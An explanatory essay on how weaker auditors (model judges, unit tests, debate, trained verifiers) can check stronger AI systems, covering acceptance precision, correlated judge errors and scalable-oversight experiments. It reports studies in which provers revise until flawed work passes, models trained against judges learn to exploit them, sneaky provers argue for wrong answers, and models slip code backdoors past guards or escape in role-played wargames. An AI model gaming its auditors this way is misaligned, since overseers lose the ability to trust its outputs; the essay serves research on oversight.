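In the email example the lawyer can't be wrong, because her opinion defines what counts as privileged. Most AI outputs have neither such a definition nor a formal proof. Instead, a language model grades another model's legal memo, or developers use unit tests, which run a program on a few chosen inputs, to decide whether new code is ready. These auditors accept some wrong outputs and reject some right ones, so how much an acceptance means depends on the prover as well as the auditor.

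### What an acceptance is worth

Let p be the share of the prover's outputs that are right, t the share of right outputs that the auditor accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Then a share pt of all outputs is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted output is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

An auditor with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 accepts 90% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If half of 10,000 outputs are right, it accepts 4,500 right ones and 250 wrong ones, so an accepted output is right about 95% of the time. If only 1% are right, as might happen on a harder task, the same auditor accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so an accepted output is right only about 15% of the time.

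An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by t/f, which is 18 here. Even odds become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99. For accepted outputs to be right 95% of the time on the harder task, the auditor would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of its current rate. As the prover moves on to harder work, the auditor has to become much stricter for its acceptances to remain as useful.

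### Trying again until something passes

A prover that is right 1% of the time could keep trying until the auditor accepts something, but this doesn't raise the 15% chance that an accepted attempt is right. Each attempt has a 0.9% chance of being right and accepted and a 4.95% chance of being wrong and accepted, and that ratio stays the same however many attempts were rejected before it.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this limit the precision ceiling. By his formula, the chance of ending up with a right answer in this example is 15.4% × (1 − 0.9415ᴺ) after N attempts. That is 7% for 10 attempts and 15.3% for 100, and further attempts add almost nothing. At least one of the 100 attempts is right 63% of the time, but the auditor can't reliably tell which.

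When tasks vary in difficulty, retrying can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the prover is right 90% of the time on half the tasks and 1% of the time on the others. With one attempt per task, nearly all accepted answers come from the easy half, and 94% of them are right. With unlimited attempts, every hard task eventually gets an accepted answer, and the share of accepted answers that are right drops to 57%.

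Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model cannot match a strong one by retrying if the strong model's first answers are right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. They also found that the best number of attempts can be zero if wrong answers do enough harm. When accepted answers are right 15% of the time, this happens once the harm from a wrong answer reaches a fifth of the benefit from a right one.

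### Average errors and worst-case errors

All this assumes that f stays fixed. A measured f of 5% is an average over the wrong outputs that some prover produced, and two different kinds of auditor can have it. One errs at random, so every wrong output has a 5% chance of passing each time. The other always accepts the same one wrong output in 20 and always rejects the rest. Repeating the audit exposes most of the first auditor's mistakes but none of the second's. Like the auditor that compares only last digits, the second has good average-case soundness but no worst-case soundness, because a prover that knows which wrong outputs it accepts can produce one every time.

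Language models seem to be closer to the second kind. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems that eight language models had judged. At least six of the eight accepted a third of these answers.

The prover doesn't need to know the weak spots in advance. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoner that learns from the verifier which step is faulty, replaces that step and tries again until the whole solution passes. Even against the auditor that errs at random, a prover that is always wrong has a 95% chance of being accepted within 59 attempts. The revised solutions may also differ from those used to measure the 5% rate, so the true rate could be much higher. Letting the prover argue can also help it. In an informal experiment described in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*,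 AI auditors changed their verdict to compliant in 12% of cases after the audited system replied without new evidence.

Training does this more thoroughly. Suppose a company trains a model on its own accepted outputs for the hard task. About 85% of those outputs are wrong in ways the auditor misses. The next version will make more such errors, so f goes up. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with such feedback may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

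The false acceptance rate can change even if nobody trains a model against the auditor. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on a standard set of coding problems. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a stronger model's accepted programs are less often wrong, because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every right program passed, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong one's.

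An auditor's error rates therefore need measuring again whenever the prover changes, which requires outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using its verdicts can't reduce the number of such outputs needed by more than half.

### Adding more auditors

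Suppose an output must pass two auditors, each of which accepts 5% of wrong outputs (f = 0.05). If their errors are independent, both accept a wrong output 0.25% of the time. If the second auditor accepts 60% of the wrong outputs that the first accepts, both accept a wrong output 3% of the time.

This makes a big difference on the task where only 1% of outputs are right. If each auditor independently accepts 90% of the right ones, an output that passes both is right 77% of the time when their false acceptances are independent, but only 21% when they share 60% of their false acceptances. Either way, the pair accepts only 81% of the right outputs. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes, every additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

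Two auditors could realistically share 60% of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two auditors' errors have that correlation (ρ = 0.56) and each auditor accepts a wrong output with probability f = 0.05, both accept it with probability f² + ρf(1 − f), or 2.9%.

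For n judges with average correlation ρ, statisticians often calculate an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges there are. The table lists measurements from three groups, including one from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels for online shops.

| Measured by | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
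|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last column measures how much information the votes carry. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, as Hossain and colleagues point out.

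Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so part of the 9% counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreement. But the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes on a separate task, choosing the better response, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the dependence.

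Other studies compare the wrong answers themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. (This 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, unlike the 60% in the example above.) More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

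Requiring every auditor to accept can't increase false acceptances, but taking a majority vote can. Iyengar shows that a vote lowers the precision ceiling on a task exactly when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. In his test, each call went to one of the eight judges, chosen at random. On the mathematics problems, the majority of nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call (about 5% more), and 95.5% of right answers, compared with 93.1% (about 3% more). The effect on the final results was negligible, so the eight additional calls would mostly waste money. On a set of hard science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers than a single call did, and nine calls improved the results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

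### Grading an auditor's independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose that every audit of an AI agent should report how independent it was, using three grades, each from 0 to 3. The first covers who controls and pays the auditor. The second covers how much the auditor shares with the audited system, such as the model, tools and hosting. The third covers who could have altered the evidence undetected. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a failure in any one of them is enough to ruin the audit. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it runs the audited company's model on the agent's own account of what it did.

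They argue against relying on many similar auditors because, if a shared component makes all of them miss a fault with probability γ, adding more cannot reduce the risk of missing it below γ. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1%, so if γ is above 1%, adding one independent reviewer to the first is better than adding any number of similar ones. They also calculate that a conventional internal audit with the same model family would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They chose the values behind this figure rather than measuring them.

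The second grade depends on a list of shared components, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest this is a poor guide. An auditor with a different vendor, model family and set of tools earns a 2. Yet leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, though, so this doesn't make them good auditors. A panel of both kinds voted slightly less accurately on this dataset than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did by themselves. It seems better to measure shared errors on outputs whose correctness is known. Ghanem and Al-Bander allow a 3 for a fixed program that anyone can rerun, which makes sense because such a program shares no training with the AI system.

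### Verifying a learned predictor

Suppose a hospital buys a program that predicts from a scan whether a tumour is malignant, and the seller claims that hardly any program of the same type could do better. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how many labelled examples a buyer needs to check such a claim when the seller may lie and has unlimited computing power. The examples must come from a source the hospital trusts and from the population on which the hospital will use the program.

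Checking is easy if some program of this type makes no mistakes. The hospital tries the seller's program on about 1/ε² random scans and accepts it if its error rate appears to be below ε. Finding a program that accurate takes at least about d/ε scans, where d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns programs of this type can fit. With ε = 1% and d = 1,000,000, checking takes roughly 10,000 scans and finding takes roughly 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

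Usually no program of the type is perfect. If the seller's program is wrong on 15% of scans, the hospital can measure that, but it can't easily tell whether a much better program exists. Sometimes the seller can prove that none does. For example, suppose each program predicts a side effect whenever a dose reaches some threshold, and the seller recommends a threshold of 40 mg. The seller points out that 10% of patients took less than 40 mg and had the side effect, while another 10% took more and didn't. Any threshold of 40 mg or higher is wrong about the first group, and any lower threshold is wrong about the second. So every threshold is wrong for at least 10% of patients, and the seller's, which is wrong for 20%, makes at most twice as many errors as the best one. To confirm this, the hospital only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups.

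Goldwasser and colleagues use certificates like this for a richer class of rules built from many thresholds. With the prover's help, the verifier needs roughly the square root of the number of examples it would take to estimate the best possible error rate alone, perhaps 1,000 instead of a million. In another of their protocols, the prover needs labels for inputs it chooses, but the verifier needs only random examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for such protocols. But Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which checking takes about as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor, so a prover can't always reduce the number of examples an auditor needs by much.

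A successful check also concerns only average accuracy, so it doesn't tell a doctor whether the prediction for today's patient is right. Self-proving models are meant to fill that gap by supporting each answer with an interactive proof. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, requires the model to answer correctly and convince a fixed verifier with high probability over inputs from a given distribution. A model can learn this from records of conversations in which the verifier accepted. It can also learn by trial and error, which needs no records but requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. Unlike a learned auditor, this verifier is safe to train against, because its soundness holds for every prover.

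### Learning to check reasoning

Most reasoning in ordinary language has no such verifier, so somebody has to train one. Balcan and colleagues calculate how many examples it takes to train a verifier that reads a solution step by step and stops at the first faulty step. They assume a perfect verifier is among a known set of candidates. The table applies their bounds to a million candidates, with a 99% chance that training succeeds.

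| Training data | Examples | What the learned verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions, each marked with its first faulty step | 1,842 | Judges 99% of solutions from the same source correctly |
| Random problems, each with all its correct solutions | 1,842 | On 99% of problems, accepts every correct solution and no others |
| Random problems, each with one correct solution picked at random | About 7 billion | Never accepts a faulty solution and, on 99% of problems, accepts at least 99% of the correct ones |

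The number in the first row comes from a short calculation. A candidate that misjudges more than 1% of solutions has less than one chance in 100 million of getting all 1,842 examples right. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them gets every example right is below 1%. But this guarantees soundness only in the average case, and a reasoner that revises its solutions after each rejection can still get a wrong one accepted.

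The second row gives worst-case soundness on nearly all problems with the same number of examples, but each example is much harder to get because it must include every correct solution. The learner can then treat any departure from that list as a mistake. The guarantee also requires a finite set of possible steps. Textbooks rarely list every correct solution, and a verifier trained on a partial list may reject valid reasoning that the list leaves out.

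In the third row, the learner accepts a solution only if every candidate verifier that fits the examples so far accepts it. One of those candidates is the perfect verifier, so no faulty solution can pass. The learner rejects too many correct solutions at first and improves slowly. In general, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of candidates instead of its logarithm. Some sets of candidates have a structure that allows the learner to use far fewer examples, but nobody has shown that verifiers for everyday reasoning have such a structure.

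### Whether checking is easier than producing

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he called "verifier's law". He started from the observation that many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. The AI alignment theorist John Wentworth had argued in 2022 that checking is not generally easier than producing.

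Balcan and colleagues' framework includes a case where checking a solution is easier than finding one and a case where building the verifier is about as hard as building a solver. In the first, exactly one assignment of true-or-false values satisfies a list of conditions. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast program can always find the correct one. In the second, a problem has one accepted solution, and the verifier must reject any step that departs from it. Anyone with this verifier can find the solution by trying each possible step until one passes, then repeating this for the next step. With 50 possible steps and a solution 20 steps long, that takes at most 1,000 checks, so a verifier this strict can easily be turned into a solver.

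Checking can also be harder than producing. For example, multiplying two secret primes is easy, but confirming that a number is such a product is hard without knowing the primes. Similarly, a software company can keep a back door out of its product by not writing one, but a customer has to search all the code to rule one out. Some complexity results also show that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a filter much weaker than the system it screens cannot catch every harmful output.

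Wei's observation holds when the finished output contains all the evidence and a fixed test covers everything the user wants, as with a sudoku grid, the factors of a number or a formal proof of an agreed statement. Wentworth is right about tasks that require something to be absent, such as a back door, or that depend on effects nobody can observe yet. He is also right when the checker would need the same knowledge as the producer, as in a medical diagnosis with no later test to confirm it. Some tasks combine both kinds. For example, unit tests quickly check a program on the inputs they cover but show little about the rest.

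If the verifier's law is right, training against an easy but imperfect check works well at producing outputs that pass, which should worry anyone who relies on such a check. For a sudoku grid, passing means solving the puzzle, but for a memo graded by a language model, it may mean exploiting whatever the grader overlooks.

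## What experiments show about the gap between auditor and system

To find out how much weaker an auditor can be than the system it audits, researchers can pair many auditors with many systems and count how often each auditor wins. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with 14 language models and four games. In each game, a player called the Houdini tries to get something past a player called the Guard. Nearly every model played both roles in every game.

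### Ratings for auditors and systems

The measure comes from chess. If the Guard has Elo rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Each model gets one rating as Guard and another as Houdini, fitted to its results in the game. A Guard has a 50% chance of beating a Houdini with the same rating, and about a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then plotted both ratings against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

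| Game | The Guard's task | What happens as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players by discussion and vote | Both sides get better, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Judges get better, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden fault | Both sides get better, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
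| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | Guards get better, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the least impressive of the four despite looking the best, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. All four figures are also extrapolations to a gap of 400 points, because the strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart.

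The setup of each game also affected the results. Stronger Houdinis did better in Backdoor Code because they more often produced a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and many were obvious to people. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and determined whether the AI system had escaped, so the result depends partly on what that model treated as plausible.

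### Chains of overseers

A Guard that can't oversee a much stronger system might still oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for its steps. The percentages in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

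For example, suppose each extra point of general rating adds one point to a model's rating as either Guard or Houdini, and a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general rating. Suppose also that the system to be overseen is 500 points above the first Guard.

| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
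| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Shorter steps are safer, but a chain needs more of them, so here the best chain barely improves on a single step. Now suppose the Guard's advantage is 1,500 points and the target is 2,000 points above the Guard. A single step succeeds 5% of the time, and a chain of ten succeeds more than 99% of the time. Chains help a lot only in games that already favour the Guard strongly. Engels and colleagues find that one step is generally best if a Houdini would usually beat a Guard of the same general ability.

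The experiments tested only single steps. The calculation for a whole chain assumes that a model which loses to one Guard is fit to be the next, but failing to sneak a backdoor past a reviewer doesn't show that a model can be trusted to review. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although neighbouring models in a chain may well miss the same problems.

### Stronger systems make less obvious mistakes

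Models in these games were told to deceive, but a system that is trying to be right can also get mistakes past its auditor. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Each of 15 models solved problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged solutions by all 15 without seeing an answer key.

The judges accepted most right answers from every solver, but how often they rejected wrong answers depended heavily on which solver wrote them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every right solution, its acceptance of a Qwen3-32B solution would raise the odds that the solution is right by a factor of only 1.2. Alibaba made both Qwen models, so shared errors may explain part of the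 drop, but nearly every judge showed the same pattern.

Zhou and colleagues examined wrong solutions to see why a strong solver's errors are harder for a judge to catch. Weak solvers contradict themselves or make calculation errors, which a judge can notice without understanding the problem. A strong solver may miss a case at the start and then reason consistently from there, so the finished solution looks correct.

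On harder problems, judges rejected more right answers but didn't consistently get worse at catching wrong ones. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which gave up the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving. When their own answer was wrong, they rejected a right one. In 39% of the cases where judges rejected a right answer to a hard problem, their written reasoning contained a mistake in solving it.

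Qwen2.5-7B, a weak judge, improved results about as much as GPT-4o, a strong one, on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones and on solutions by strong models, but in these cases both judges produced gains of about 10 percentage points at most. Judges helped more when the solver was weaker. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions and by 2.5 points afterwards.

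Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date. The pattern is more likely to hold, because it depends on the gap in capability between the two models.

### Grading proofs with and without a model solution

Newer studies test auditors on proofs that are written in ordinary mathematical language and have already been graded by human experts. Most of the problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge saw only the problem and the proof. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good proofs accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected, so random guessing scores 50%.

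The averages ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a small gap for models of very different sizes. Nearly all of the gap came from accepting flawed proofs, which is more dangerous than rejecting good ones. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the two leading models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting good proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also less consistent when asked to judge the same proof three times.

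Naik and colleagues found two common ways a judge let an error through. Sometimes it repeated the faulty step and accepted it. At other times it filled in a missing argument itself and passed the proof. One of their new prompts uses this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. No single prompt caught every error, but with a set of 12, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of the errors in 140 flawed proofs.

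Strict prompts also reject many good proofs, so the final method queries the model 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the verdicts are favourable. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with the leading models or slightly better. The small model evidently had the mathematical ability already, but its prompts came from a search that Claude Code, a strong model, carried out using proofs with known errors.

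The gap disappears without any such search if the judge can read a correct solution. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges the problem, a model solution and the proof to be graded. On 200 proofs, they agreed with the human decision to pass or fail at these rates:

| Judge | Agreement with human graders | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
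| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | nothing |

GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. The sample is too small to rank the top four, but two cheap models did about as well as models that cost up to 100 times more. Grayzel suggests that the model solution spares the judge some of the work. That is plausible, although the two studies also used different pass marks and shared only one leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Grayzel is right, the cheap judge isn't really a weak auditor, because somebody stronger has already solved the problem for it. An open problem has no model solution to give the judge.

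Grayzel also combined the three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark, about a third of which were good. When all three had to agree, they accepted 78% of the good proofs, and about one in seven of the proofs they accepted was bad. These figures imply that the panel accepted about 7% of the bad proofs. If a prover attempted harder problems and only 5% of its proofs were good, more than 60% of the proofs the panel accepted would be bad.

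Some judges also trust the question too much, and can accept a bad proof even if they know enough algebra to reject it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university mathematics, included a false statement. Several provers invented an algebraic fact to "prove" it, and nearly every leading judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. In another problem, half of the statement was false, and the better provers gave a counterexample. Gemini 3.0 Pro also gave one of them 0.9, explaining that it took off marks because the problem probably expected a proof.

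When a strong judge is too scarce to check every answer, a weak judge can handle some of them. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) works out when to use each, assuming that the weak judge's score for an answer equals the answer's chance of being right. The best policy is then to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest to the strong judge. But scores can meet this assumption and still be useless. If 60% of all answers are right and the weak judge gives every answer 0.6, the scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Real scores are also often inaccurate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes weak judges as noisy and prone to accepting wrong answers, and warns that with a plain average of their scores, the worst judges make the combined score less accurate.

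### A verifier trained alongside its prover

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a verifier specifically for proofs. They started with 17,503 contest problems. Experts scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list the issues in a proof and then score it. It earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

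A verifier could still get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. When the meta-verifier's verdict became part of the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. The meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, so they are weaker evidence than an expert's ratings would be.

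Training then rewarded the prover for proofs that the verifier accepted. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. People labelled these at first, but in the last two rounds a program labelled them by running the verifier many times on each proof. A proof got a low score if several of the verifier's reports identified a serious flaw and the meta-verifier confirmed it, and it counted as correct if no report contained a genuine flaw.

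Experts graded the final system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. So for contest problems, repeated checking by a trained verifier predicted well which proofs experts would accept.

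However, this evidence concerns a verifier and a prover of equal strength. In each round, the prover was trained from a copy of the verifier, and the final system used a single model for both jobs. The labelling method also has the weakness of any auditor trained on its own acceptances, because a flaw that every run misses enters the training data as a correct proof. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but those experts could still follow the proofs.

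### Questioning the prover

The judges described so far read a finished solution. An auditor that can ask questions might do better, as in an interactive proof. In the *Trust but Verify* experiments, the prover answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its reasoning into three to five short claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds least convincing. The exchange can last up to 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

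The first two rows of the table come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The other three come from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions from many fields.

| Prover and verifier | Answers counted as reliable | Right among those | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
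| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

Haiku was a useful auditor of Sonnet on the first set, but on the second, the answers it approved were right less often than those it didn't approve. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to Haiku challenging what it dimly recognises and accepting what it can't evaluate at all. This is a particularly bad way for an auditor to fail, because it most readily approves the answers it is least able to check.

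The knowledge a verifier needs depends on the kind of mistake. GPT-5.4-mini approved only 16% of the chemistry answers in the first set, and every answer it approved was right. Many of these questions need a long derivation, and a small model can detect a step that doesn't follow from the last without having the answer. If the prover instead gets a fact wrong, the verifier needs that fact to catch the mistake. The results for the strongest pair also varied by field. The mathematics answers that Gemini approved were right 77% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. In engineering, the approved answers were right less often than the rest (31% against 56%), though there were only 25 engineering questions.

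It is less clear that the questioning was worthwhile. Sonnet also answered each question eight times with no auditor, and an answer counted as reliable if all eight agreed. This covered 72% of the first set, and 91.5% of those answers were right, which is better than the result with Haiku, but it took eight model calls per question instead of about three. The two methods miss different errors, though. When Haiku had to make at least one challenge before accepting, 54% of the questions passed both Haiku's audit and the agreement test, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

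In all these runs, the prover defended the answer it judged best. *Trust but Verify* makes no claim about a prover that chooses arguments to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

### Debate with and without hidden evidence

An opponent can look for such weaknesses on the auditor's behalf. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Each model defended a different answer and quoted from the text. After the debates, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Later the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge was a weaker model but could see everything. The gains were much smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate evidently helped Khan's judges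 partly by showing them passages they hadn't seen, which is different from helping them understand an argument.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what helps a weak judge when no information is hidden. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its answer, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In one of the two conditions compared, a critic first agrees or disagrees with the answer, and may take whichever side it believes.

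The critic helped in three of five pairings, lowering the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in each. For example, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score for judging answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro by 14 points, where the score counts right and wrong answers equally. The critic made no measurable difference when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B, or when Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B.

The critic helped in pairings where it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. It didn't help where the two were about equally good and the judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This pattern is a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so one written critique gave nearly all the benefit.

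A company could check both conditions before it relies on debate. But if the critic is honest and a better auditor than the judge, the judge could do well here just by believing it. A critic that sometimes lies would be a harder test, because the judge would also have to resist it when it lies.

People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The judges chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

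With debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Debate therefore helped people correct mistakes, but with two options to choose from, 57.6% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted combination of several people's votes gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. I would be sceptical of that claim, because accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant in their own test.

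Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, so these results don't show much about judges who lack the knowledge. Groups of models that discussed the question did no better than single models. In groups of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

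Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, which puts far more pressure on the judge. A review by Carro and colleagues describes a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained on a weaker judge's verdicts got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training led to less exploitation than ordinary training with an AI judge.

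### Training the prover to be checkable

Developers can train the prover to write solutions that a weak auditor can check, instead of strengthening the auditor. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name *prover-verifier games*, at first for yes-or-no questions. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to school mathematics. A helpful prover tries to convince a much smaller verifier of right answers, while a sneaky prover argues for wrong ones. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, the provers learn to convince the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

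The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people in a hurry to check, but it solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*. It arises partly because one model must both find the answer and explain it in a way that suits the verifier.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the answer right. After its training stops, a translator learns to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answer. Half of the time, the translator also plays the sneaky role, in which it's told the right answer so that it can argue for a wrong one.

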